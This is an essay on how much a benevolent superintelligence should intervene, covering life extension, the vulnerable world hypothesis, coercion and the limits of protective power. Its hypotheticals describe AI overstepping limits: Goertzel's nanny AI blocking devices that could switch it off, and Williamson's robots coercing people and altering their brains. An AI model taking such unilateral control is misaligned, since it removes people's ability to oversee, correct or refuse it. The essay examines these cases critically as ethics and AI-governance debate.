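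In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, but building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If medicine developed with superintelligence could add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would fall to about 33%.

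People could also build it later, after more work on safety. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, because people die during the wait. He suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully. The best delay is longer if people care less about distant years, or if they value a tenth extra century less than the first. It is shorter if society gives priority to the worst off, since the old and the sick have the least time left.

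The calculation's main weakness is that it counts only people alive today. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that this is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered. Anyone who also counts the people who might live in later centuries will accept far less risk. Bostrom also admits that an effective treatment for ageing found without superintelligence could justify waiting much longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65 without being killed by an AI, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

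The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient accepts the risk for herself, but whoever launches a superintelligence accepts it for everybody, including people who don't want to live another thousand years.

Bostrom's argument is simpler when applied to a superintelligence that already exists and has earned people's trust, because the risk of extinction no longer has to be weighed against the deaths. If such a machine held back from curing ageing so that human biologists could find the cure themselves, many millions of people would die for every year the search took.

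### How long people want to live

All this assumes that people want to go on living, and some advocates go further and claim that no reflective person would want to keep death. *How much is enough in a perfect world* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reported two studies that bear on this claim. They asked paid members of an online panel how long they would choose to live, first if they aged normally and then if a magic pill kept them young. Participants could answer "Forever".

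The first study covered 2,392 people in nine places. The median answer was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with the pill, and 29.3% chose to live for ever if they could stay young. The second study covered more than 5,600 people in 27 countries. The table gives median answers, in years, for six of the countries in both studies.

| Country | Normal ageing (second study) | Eternal youth (first study) | Eternal youth (second study) |
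|---|---|---|---|
| India | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Japan | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 90 | 199.5 | 120 |
| Australia | 90 | 150 | 150 |
| United States | 95 | 150 | 250 |
| Peru | 88.5 | 150 | 500 |

Hornsey and colleagues had predicted that people would set more modest ideals in countries where Buddhism, Confucianism or Hinduism has been influential, and the medians fit that prediction. With the pill, the median choice was 100 years in those countries and 150 elsewhere. The medians for single countries are less reliable. Peru's rose from 150 to 500 between the studies and China's fell from 199.5 to 120, so many people were probably just choosing a large round number.

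Americans were also divided in a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of about 2,000 people. In it, 56% said they would not want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120, and 38% said they would, although 68% thought most other people would.

The claim that no reflective person wants death kept is therefore false if it means that everyone would choose to live for ever. Williams had thought about death more than most, and he did not want to live for ever. But the people surveyed were describing ideals for their own lives. A man who hopes to die at 100 isn't saying that his neighbour should die then, or that anyone should die of a stroke at 60. He also isn't committed to dying at 100, since the respondents were about 40 on average and may change their minds later.

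Bostrom cites evidence that many people want to keep living even when they are old and ill. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people making decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued that time. When asked again a year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less.

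He uses this study against what he calls the "full cup" view, that life after about seventy adds little because a person has already had a full one. He suspects that people who hold it are thinking of the pain, loneliness and frailty that now come with old age. Hornsey and colleagues' results support him only in part. A guarantee of youth raised the median ideal lifespan by just 30 years, so frailty can't be the only reason people want their lives to end. However, the question offered the pill only to the person answering, so some may have pictured outliving all their friends.

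The surveys also weaken the case for Bostrom's figure of 97%. A woman might expect 40 more years of life, or 80 with the pill, after which she would want to die. If years beyond that are worth nothing to her, a superintelligence improves her prospects only if its chance of killing everyone is below 50%.

### Refusing to be saved

Some people refuse a treatment that would save their lives. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and in many countries doctors have to accept this from a competent adult. A superintelligence could often develop a treatment the person would accept, such as a blood substitute that their faith allows. It should also check that the person isn't refusing because of pain, poverty or pressure from a relative who would inherit.

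A few people will still refuse a cure after the superintelligence has dealt with those reasons. Yudkowsky's rule that human helpers should accept an informed refusal fits these people too. He did not extend the rule to a genie asked to grant a fatal wish, but someone who declines a cure is asking to be left alone, and the superintelligence could treat them only by force. Parents who refuse a cure for their child are in a different position, because the child is the one who would die.

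Asking whether the person would later regret the choice doesn't settle such cases, because death leaves no future self to regret anything. Yudkowsky gives weight to future regret, and says that if a person's future self "would predictably shriek in horror", that may outweigh a present whim. To apply this test, the superintelligence would have to predict how the woman would feel if it cured her by force. Nearly everyone who recovers and then lives well is glad to be alive, so this version of the test would override almost every refusal. The same method could justify forced religious conversion, provided that the converts ended up happy.

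A better test is whether the refusal matches what the person thinks at other times. If a Jehovah's Witness has held her faith for thirty years and gives the same answer every time, her refusal reflects her own settled views. The cure should stay available for as long as she lives, in case she changes her mind.

### A crisis that passes

A man who wants to die on the night his wife leaves usually fails this test, because he didn't want to die last month and probably won't next month. In 1978 the American psychologist Richard Seiden traced 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves in San Francisco between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, though this figure doesn't show how many were glad to have been stopped.

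A superintelligence should therefore stop him, stay with him, and treat any depression that is distorting his judgement. Bostrom counts suicidal depression among the causes of death that a superintelligence could reduce. By intervening, it would be acting on the wishes the man has had for most of his life, not replacing them with its own.

Sometimes the wish to die doesn't pass. A man of 400 might be healthy and not depressed, but have no categorical desires left and have said calmly for years that he has had enough. If Williams was right, there would eventually be many people like him, and the superintelligence should let him die.

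It is hard to decide how long to wait. A ten-year delay uses up a quarter of the remaining years of someone who has forty left, but less than 1% for someone who can expect 1,400. This is a reason to make longer-lived people wait longer, if they aren't suffering in the meantime. But a superintelligence could always find a reason to wait another year, and a man who never got his answer would be no freer than Caroline. The superintelligence should therefore tell him at the start how long the wait will be, and keep to it.

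### Rulers who never leave and children who are never born

Old age has ended the rule of some dictators whose subjects could not remove them. Francisco Franco governed Spain from the end of its civil war in 1939 until he died in 1975, and with a treatment for ageing he might still be governing. A milder version of this happens in science. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early and found that researchers who had not worked with them published markedly more in those fields after their deaths.

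These are real drawbacks of longer lives, but ageing is a terrible way to avoid them. It kills everyone else along with the dictator, and it doesn't reliably end his regime. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations. Nobody living in a world without ageing would introduce it to get rid of a ruler or free up professorships. Term limits can remove people from their posts without killing them. Dictators ignore term limits, so people would need some other way to remove them, and they may want a superintelligence's help.

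Having fewer children is a more serious drawback. If births stay constant, a population eventually settles at the number of annual births multiplied by the average lifespan. About 130 million babies are born each year, so with lives of 1,400 years the population would reach about 180 billion. To keep it at today's 8.2 billion, people could have only about 6 million babies a year, fewer than one for every twenty born now.

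A superintelligence might make room for many more people, on Earth or elsewhere, but births could not continue at the present rate forever without ever more room. On the view that only existing people can be harmed, children who are never conceived lose nothing. Fewer births would still harm people who want to raise a child and can't, and perhaps everyone who would miss having young people around.

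Some communities might reasonably choose very long lives and few children, while others might prefer something like the present pattern, in which parents grow old and die, making room for new children. A superintelligence could leave that choice to each community as long as every member could decide whether to age. A community that withheld anti-aging treatment from a member who wanted it would be forcing that person to age and die so that others could have children.

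## Catastrophe and coercion

A community that withheld anti-ageing treatment from one of its members probably wouldn't stop because a superintelligence advised it to. Somebody would have to overrule the community. Curing a disease rarely requires overruling anyone, because the patient usually wants the cure and nobody wants to preserve the disease. When people cause the harm, preventing it requires power over them, and they may have good reason to fear that power.

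Catastrophe is harm on the scale of a civilisation, especially harm that can't be undone, such as an engineered plague that kills most of humanity. Coercion is using force or threats to make someone act against their will. A superintelligence might have to coerce everybody if it did everything possible to prevent catastrophe, but it might have to let a few people ruin the world if it refused ever to coerce anyone. Natural disasters don't pose this difficulty, because a superintelligence could, for example, deflect an asteroid without interfering in anybody's life.

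### Inventions that could ruin a civilisation

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

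His main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Nuclear bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could close its physics departments, but some of the students it sent home would work out why. It could confiscate glass, but plenty of pieces would remain. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what happened would soon destroy many cities.

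The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He leaves the hypothesis open but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is more sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily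 on governance.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability. The minimum a superintelligence would have to do differs greatly among them, though he doesn't ask that question.

| Vulnerability | Example | Who causes it | Least a superintelligence would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden accident | A physics experiment starts a process that destroys the planet | People who mean no harm | Warn them |
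| Rewarded attack | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes almost unharmed | A few states | Assure each state that the other can't strike |
| Many small harms | Burning fuel heats the Earth by 15 or 20°C | Millions of people with ordinary motives | Offer something cheaper, or enforce a limit |
| Easy mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people who want destruction | Stop every one of them in time |

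Accidents are the catastrophes that a superintelligence could prevent with the least power over people. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. If a similar mistake had been about to destroy the world, the scientists would have been grateful for a warning, and a superintelligence would not have needed to coerce them.

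A superintelligence could also remove much of the incentive for harms that millions of people cause together. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1% of income might persuade half the world's population to do something that would ruin civilisation if that many people did it. Cheap clean energy would reverse the incentive to pollute. Rival states might welcome inspections because each fears an attack. But warnings, bargains and inspection treaties will not dissuade someone who wants to destroy a city.

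### Why rare disasters become likely

Even a small annual risk of catastrophe adds up to a large one over a long enough period. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. To have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 years, it needs an annual risk of about one in a million. Preventing catastrophe is therefore a demanding task even when the annual risk is only 0.1%, because that risk must fall by a factor of 1,000.

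Suppose everyone gains access to a tool that could cause a catastrophe, and each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year. We would then expect about eight uses a year, and the chance of a year without any would be roughly 0.03%. An ordinary police force that stopped 99% of attempts would still leave a disaster about every 12 years on average. To reduce the expected rate to one use in a million years, a superintelligence would have to stop all but one in 8 million attempts.

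Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and can't be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Better schools or psychiatric care might halve that number, but he estimates that this would reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the tool would be. Devastating civilisation could take one attacker or several thousand. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any of four successive factors of ten, halving the number of willing attackers makes a difference in only about 7.5% of cases, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale.

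These calculations assume that the risk stays the same, but it could fall. If an annual risk of 0.1% halved every century, civilisation would have about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against, and a superintelligence could do this much faster than people can. It could design air filters that remove any virus, or vaccines that work within a day. Such defences need little power over anyone, so a restrained superintelligence should try them first. But Bostrom warns that defending against some weapons may always be harder than attacking with them.

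Where defences fail, he sees no general protection except watching people closely enough to stop them in time. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and refer anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. At $140 per person each year, the system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. He also imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, or 800,000 innocent people if there were 8,000 plotters.

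Bostrom doesn't recommend this system. He says it could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual, and that a world government enforcing it could become permanently corrupt. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth these risks.

A superintelligence with good aims would avoid some of these dangers, because it wouldn't sell the recordings or use them against critics. It could also start with much less surveillance. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. A superintelligence could watch those companies and the world's stocks of uranium, and watch more widely only when people could make a dangerous tool from ordinary materials. Many people would still change how they behaved if they knew something was always listening, even if it meant well.

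### The nanny and the gatekeeper

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed building a machine for this job before building a full superintelligence. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI about as far above people as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would delay the "Singularity", the point at which self-improving machines transform the world beyond prediction, until people understood how to make it go well. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever.

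Goertzel argues for an AI nanny because of the danger from new weapons, but he would also have it help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. It would also prevent any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals, which could include encrypted messages, private laboratories, or a device for switching the nanny off.

His main safeguard is that the nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This would protect minorities poorly. If most people feared a small religious sect, they might not object to the nanny searching its members' homes every night.

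Goertzel agrees that the idea is odious. He says he hates bosses and bureaucracies, but he compares the nanny to government, which he also finds offensive but necessary. He challenges critics to find a realistic alternative that is less odious. He also imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw just after the nanny takes over, and answers only "Oops." According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully benevolent AI. If they are right, a nanny can't give people much extra time to solve those problems.

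Their objection matters less for a superintelligence that people have good reason to trust, but such a machine still needs a limit on its power. Goertzel admits that his 200-year limit is arbitrary, and that people who were ready after 20 years would have to wait another 180. But a fixed date at least prevents the nanny from deciding for itself that people aren't ready yet.

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a machine with a much smaller job. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises his "Gatekeeper" as a superintelligence that interferes as little as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another one. People would have helper robots slightly less intelligent than they are, and some would merge with machines, but technological progress would never get past that limit.

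The Gatekeeper, whose one rule is to prevent a second superintelligence, resembles a restrained superintelligence because it leaves people nearly everything to do for themselves. But it would let them suffer agony and die of cancer when it could help, and its rule could stop them from ever building another machine that would. It also wouldn't prevent nuclear war, because its rule would still be satisfied if people killed each other with existing weapons.

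The Gatekeeper might at first have to watch only a few enormous data centres, but its job would grow. As computers and AI training methods improved, people could build a dangerous system with less and less equipment, until the Gatekeeper had to watch computers in ordinary homes. A rule to interfere "as little as necessary" therefore sets no fixed limit. Tegmark's "Protector God" also interferes sparingly but hides itself, which raises the separate question of whether people should know who protects them.

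### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Preventing extinction isn't enough, because a civilisation could survive and still be terrible. If computers can hold conscious minds, a cruel ruler could create far more victims than the number of people who have ever lived. Some researchers call outcomes like this s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering. Such a future would count as a success in the survival figures above.

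Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, illustrates the danger with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are minds running on computers in "polises", each perhaps a few metres across and holding trillions of citizens or more. The polises are at peace, but Yudkowsky doubts this would last. If attacking is easier than defending, one aggressor can destroy the rest. If defending is easier, the rulers of a "hell polis" can torture trillions of people, over a hundred times the number now alive, behind defences that nobody can break.

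He compares founding one independent polis after another to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each polis had a 1% chance of becoming a hell, the chance of at least one hell would be 63% after 100 polises and over 99% after 500.

Nobody knows whether a mind running on a computer could suffer. But the possibility gives a superintelligence strong reason to act early, because it might not be able to break into a hell polis that already had good defences. Yudkowsky would also want it to prevent anyone from creating an AI on a home computer to torment, so at least one rule would apply even to a person alone with their own machine.

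### What makes a proposal a threat

The citizens of a hell polis suffer both catastrophe and coercion, and the same superintelligence could prevent both. But to stop coercion everywhere, including in ordinary lives, it would need to recognise it. A robber who says "your money or your life" and a baker who won't hand over a loaf without payment both attach conditions to what they will do, but only the robber is making a threat.

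Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" explains the difference. On his account, a proposal is a threat if carrying it out would leave the other person worse off than a baseline, and an offer if it would leave them better off. The baseline is what would normally happen, or what morality would lead one to expect. The robber's victim would normally keep both his money and his life, whereas the baker's customer would normally get no bread without paying.

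Sometimes what normally happens differs from what ought to happen. Nozick imagines a slave-owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. Compared with an ordinary day, this is an offer, but compared with how the slave ought to be treated, it is a threat. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner is threatening him.

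In his 1987 book *Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer defines the baseline entirely by rights. On his account, a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they have a right to be in relation to the person making it. It is coercive if they also have no reasonable alternative to giving in. Suppose a man in a boat will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. The swimmer has no reasonable alternative, so whether this is coercion depends on whether the boatman already had a duty to rescue him.

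### From assault to the only employer in town

A man who demands a wallet at knifepoint coerces his victim on either account. A man who walks up to a stranger and punches him makes no proposal and doesn't get the stranger to do anything, so strictly speaking the punch isn't coercion. A superintelligence that stopped only coercion would therefore prevent the robbery but not the punch. It would also need to prevent unprovoked violence, while allowing boxing matches because both fighters have agreed to them.

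Forced marriage is just as clear a case when a father threatens to beat his daughter. Suppose instead that she is 22 and he says he will stop paying her university fees unless she marries the man he has chosen. He normally pays and she would like him to continue, so on Nozick's account this is a threat. Wertheimer would first ask whether a father owes an adult daughter her fees. A superintelligence could protect her without answering that question, by making sure she could study without his money. He could still spend it as he pleased, but withholding it would no longer pressure her into the marriage.

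A superintelligence could not avoid the question of rights so easily with taxation. Governments tell people to pay or face fines or prison. On Wertheimer's account, this is coercive only if the government has no right to the money, and socialists and libertarians disagree about whether it has that right. Nozick argued that taxing people's earnings is on a par with forced labour. A superintelligence that blocked whatever it judged to be wrongful coercion would have to decide who is right about property and enforce its answer on everyone.

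If coercion means using force or threats to make people act against their will, then taxation is coercive whenever someone pays only to stay out of prison. Most people think some taxation is justified anyway, because it pays for things like courts. So a superintelligence shouldn't try to end all coercion. It could stop a government from starving people who refused to pay, and leave tax levels to voters.

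Parents also use force and threats every day. A mother straps a screaming toddler into a car seat and tells his older sister there will be no television until she has done her homework. Nozick's normal baseline suggests the mother is threatening her daughter, who usually watches television in the evening. Wertheimer's account suggests she isn't, since parents have the right to set such conditions. Yudkowsky notes that society treats parents and children as an exception to his rule about informed refusals. A superintelligence should prevent beatings but not interfere with the homework rule.

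Economic dependence is hardest to classify because the dependent person often agrees to the arrangement. Suppose the only employer in a town tells a worker to come in on Saturdays without pay or lose his job. He has no reasonable alternative, but if he has no right to the job, Wertheimer's account implies that nobody has coerced him. On Nozick's account, the demand looks more like a threat because he would normally keep his job. Either way, the employer has power over him because he can't afford to leave. A guaranteed income would remove much of that power without banning any contract. It would also help a woman who stays with a bullying husband because she can't pay rent on her own.

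People might come to depend on the superintelligence in the same way. If it provided everyone with food and medicine, that would soon be the normal course of events. On Nozick's account, it would then be making a threat if it said it would stop feeding anyone who broke its rules, even if it had never owed them food. It should therefore never use what it guarantees to control people.

### A machine that blocks illegal operations

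Yudkowsky once imagined a single machine that would prevent coercion everywhere. In 2001 he summarised the aim of a friendly AI as ending "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he thought such an AI would probably become a "Sysop" (system operator). It would be the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, as Windows is for a computer. People could do what they liked with their own share of matter, but if somebody tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the matter would not respond and they would get an "illegal operation" error.

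The Sysop would make the crime impossible, so it wouldn't have to arrest anyone. Communities could run their own systems on top of it, but those systems couldn't let people create sentient beings and abuse them. People who didn't want the new technology could stay on Earth, where Yudkowsky hoped the Sysop's presence would be "utterly unobtrusive". It would stop hell polises and aggressors without deciding what anyone should live for.

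But if the Sysop blocked every act that affected somebody without their consent, hardly anyone could do anything. A neighbour's music travels through walls, and a jogger breathes out air that other people breathe in. The Sysop would need a list of rights to determine which effects mattered, and the list would have to settle every disputed case about tax collectors and toddlers. The list also couldn't deal with the father who threatens to stop paying his daughter's fees, since he only speaks and then declines to spend his own money.

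Yudkowsky favoured the Sysop because he predicted that it would prevent great suffering, not because he considered it a basic moral principle. He said he would give up that reason if somebody showed that hell polises weren't a danger or that a Sysop wouldn't help. He also allowed that the frustration of people who hated living under a Sysop might outweigh the benefits.

In his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky gives further reasons not to build in such a rule from the start. He argues that people have hundreds of drives, and that an AI following a short list of good principles would disregard everything its programmers had left off. It might protect people from harm but take away their liberty. The programmers are also ordinary people with no special right to choose for everyone, and a rule fixed at the beginning could be very hard to remove. An AI that followed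 people's shared extrapolated wishes could instead change its rules if people would predictably come to regret them.

An AI following CEV might well still arrive at something like the Sysop's strictest rule, the ban on torture, because nearly everyone wants not to be tortured. It would hold the rule because people wanted it, and could revise the details if they turned out to be wrong.

### Respecting boundaries

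Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, starts from a different idea in a series of essays he began in 2022. He observes that living things have boundaries that control what gets in and out, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or a country's borders. He proposes that AI systems should respect such boundaries between agents.

Critch presents this as a gap in bargaining theory, which depends on what each party will get if they fail to agree but has no rule for choosing that outcome. Without one, a robber can make violence the outcome and bargain from there. Critch suggests that boundaries can supply the rule, so that if there is no deal, each party leaves the other alone. This would serve some of the same purpose as Nozick's baseline without settling what everyone deserves.

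He also gives boundaries a mathematical form. He divides the world into a person's insides *V*, an active boundary *A* (roughly, the parts she uses to act, such as her hands and voice), a passive boundary *P* (roughly, the parts the world acts on, such as her eyes and ears) and the environment *E*. Outside influence that bypasses the passive boundary can be measured as

I(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

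where *V*′ and *A*′ are the values a moment later, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. Suppose we already know a woman's state of mind and what she sees and hears. If knowing more about the outside world doesn't help us predict what she will think and do next, the measure is zero, because the world has affected her only through her senses. If somebody controls her through a chip in her brain, it is above zero. A matching measure covers what leaks out of her other than through her own actions.

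This distinguishes between kinds of surveillance. Bostrom's neck tag records what people say and do, which is already outside their minds, but a scanner that read their thoughts would cross the boundary. A superintelligence looking for plotters could therefore watch laboratories without reading minds, although many people would object to the neck tag too.

The measure works less well for threats. "Your money or your life" enters through the ears like any other remark, so it violates no boundary in this mathematical sense. To explain what is wrong with the threat, Critch has to consider the stabbing the robber threatens. Lies raise the same difficulty because they also reach people through their senses.

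A superintelligence also has to put each person's boundary ahead of any group's, and cross a group's boundary when someone inside is being tortured. A man who beats his wife may say that what happens in his house is nobody else's business, and a dictator may say the same about his country. If a superintelligence respected the boundaries of groups as firmly as those of individuals, it would protect both of them, as well as a hell polis that tortures people behind its walls.

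### When protection becomes coercive

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) shows how a machine built to prevent catastrophe could become oppressive. An inventor, Sledge, makes a discovery that others turn into weapons, and the war that follows ruins his planet. To protect people from their own folly, he builds robots to serve and obey them and guard them from harm. The robots spread to other worlds and reach the town where Underhill sells ordinary household machines.

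The robots do all the housework. They also stop Underhill from driving and shaving himself, because he might get hurt. When people stay unhappy, the robots operate on their brains. Sledge tries to destroy his creations and fails, and after they operate on him he is cheerful and no longer believes that he invented them. Underhill, who understands what has happened, assures them that he is happy, and he has nothing left to do but sit with his hands folded.

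When the robots take away Underhill's razor, they don't threaten him or make him do anything, but they violate his right to shave. When he pretends to be happy to avoid surgery, he is acting under a threat. A superintelligence that disabled a terrorist's bomb would also be interfering with someone's property against his will, but the terrorist has no right to set it off. The robots wrongly treat a danger to the person himself like a danger to others. An adult may take risks with his own safety, and may refuse rescue from death if that is his settled wish.

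When a superintelligence does have to stop someone, it should take away as little of their freedom as possible. Its power could make this easier. A government that can't be sure of finding a bomb in time may lock up anyone who seems likely to make one, but a machine that could reliably disable the bomb at the last minute wouldn't need to. The 800,000 innocent people in Bostrom's example could stay free. Plagues leave less time, because disabling the flask is useless once somebody has released the virus. The superintelligence would have to act earlier and with less certainty.

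Companies already have to decide how far their AI systems should protect people. Under the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026, if a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. If somebody's life is at risk, Claude should give basic safety information or direct them to emergency services, even if the business using Claude has told it to discuss only the business's products.

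Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, ChatGPT should likewise respect users' freedom by default but speak up about danger. It shouldn't encourage or enable self-harm, and should urge people in immediate danger to get help. For teenagers, OpenAI puts safety ahead of freedom where the two conflict. In August 2025 the company said that its staff might report an imminent threat against other people to the police, but that it was not then reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

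Both companies limit what their models may do on their own initiative. Anthropic absolutely forbids Claude to help anyone make weapons capable of killing large numbers of people, but this rule doesn't require Claude to prevent such attacks by whatever means it can. OpenAI's Model Spec says that the assistant should not become an enforcer of laws or morality. This caution makes sense for systems that see only part of a situation and that users can deceive.

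These rules favour information over control, so they would suit a superintelligence fairly well for risks that people take with their own lives. They would not be enough for catastrophe. If eight people a year tried to use a tool that could cause one, a superintelligence that only refused to help them would leave the world unprotected. It would have to stop them, so its powers need a definite limit.

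### Stopping killers without remaking them

A superintelligence might not need to watch people if it could change what they wanted. Bostrom thinks only a radical re-engineering of human nature across the whole world would remove enough of the apocalyptic residual. People could never manage this, but a superintelligence might be able to remove the wish to kill from every mind and then leave everyone alone.

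In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom describes visitors from an advanced civilisation who want to preserve Earth's ecosystem, especially its predators, by which they mean psychopathic killers, fascist thugs and despots' death squads. They would think it a tragedy if a monoculture of healthy, happy and peaceful people replaced this diversity. Bostrom calls this attitude appallingly callous. He is attacking people who admire predation in nature, but his criticism also applies to a superintelligence that left murderers alone out of respect for humanity as it is.

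One reply is that visitors who remade people to suit their own taste, without asking, would be no better. They would be treating people as property, and people could reasonably regard the change as an act of war. A world of uniformly contented people might also be less inventive and easier for a single power to control.

The reply is right about remaking people, but it doesn't justify letting the killers go on killing. The visitors could disarm the death squads without altering their members' minds. The men could still hate the same people and say so, but they could no longer murder anyone.

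Some of the men might be ashamed of their hatred, like Yudkowsky's Fred, who hopes one day to hate nobody. A superintelligence could help them change if they asked. But it shouldn't make their release from prison depend on accepting treatment, because they would then be choosing under a threat, as Underhill did. If it can stop each killing as it is about to happen, it doesn't need to imprison them, so it has no reason to offer that bargain.

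## When solving one problem means solving others

If a superintelligence stopped every bullet the death squads fired, the causes of the shooting would remain. Some of the men may have joined because they had no other work, and the ruler who armed them may never have faced an election. A superintelligence that had to remove every cause of a grave harm might set out to stop murder and end up running the economy and choosing the government. A restrained superintelligence should mostly leave those underlying problems to people.

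How much a restrained superintelligence would have to take over depends on how many causes lie behind each harm, how strong the links between them are, and whether it can stop the harm without addressing the causes.

### From a disease to a budget

Malaria is a medical problem tied to poverty. Mosquitoes spread the parasite that causes it, but a family with window screens and a clinic nearby is much safer than one without them. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) lists better living standards and the growth of cities, alongside control campaigns, as likely reasons for malaria's decline.

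Poverty in turn makes malaria control depend on politics, because most African malaria programmes rely on foreign donors. In 2025 the US government suddenly ended its support for essential malaria work. According to allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, countries' grants from the Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's malaria control, are on average 18% lower for 2026 to 2028 than before. Programmes have handed out fewer bed nets, and cases have risen in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. Floods also spread the disease in Mozambique in early 2026, so the cuts explain only part of the rise there.

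Health workers have to deal with the links between malaria and problems such as poverty and bad government because their tools are weak. Nets wear out, and the parasite adapts to the drugs. With a better tool they can sometimes ignore such links, as they did when they eradicated smallpox while much of the world was still poor. A superintelligence that invented a single-dose malaria vaccine with lifelong protection could end the disease in a country that remained poor and badly governed. How many other problems it has to solve therefore depends on its abilities as well as on the disease.

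### Famine and elections

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Amartya Sen (1999) ties famine to the form of government, claiming that no substantial famine has ever happened in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press.

Sen's explanation starts with income. When a drought ruins the harvest, a farm labourer loses his wages and can't buy grain, even if the market still has some. A government can save him by giving him paid work, and it is much more likely to do so if newspapers report the hunger, opposition parties complain about it and voters can punish ministers who ignore it. The worst case he cites is China, where nearly 30 million people died between 1958 and 1961. The government kept its disastrous policies for three years, with no free press or parliamentary opposition to challenge them. India had its last great famine in 1943, under British rule.

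The best-supported step in this chain is that governments can prevent famine. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, report that even Sen's critics accept this. Sen points out that India in 1973, and Botswana and Zimbabwe in the early 1980s, fed their people through severe natural disasters although all three were poor.

The step about lost wages fits peacetime better than war. In many African conflicts, armed men have taken people's food and animals. UN Geneva (2026) reports that conflict now accounts for more than half of the people facing severe hunger, and that famine struck both Gaza and parts of Sudan in 2025. The Food Security Portal counts 147.4 million people facing severe hunger in countries where conflict was the main cause, 87.5 million where extreme weather was, and 29.8 million where economic shocks were.

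The evidence that elections make governments act is weaker than Sen suggests. The World Peace Foundation, a research institute, counted 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen happened in countries without meaningful elections, eight in countries with unfree ones and one in an electoral democracy, Nigeria, during the Boko Haram insurgency. None happened in a liberal democracy. But the foundation gives no figures for how common each kind of government was, and Africa has had few liberal democracies. If they made up 5% of the record and were no safer than other countries, there would be a 32% chance that all 22 famines happened elsewhere (0.95²²). Seventeen of the 22 happened during conflicts, so peace may matter more than elections.

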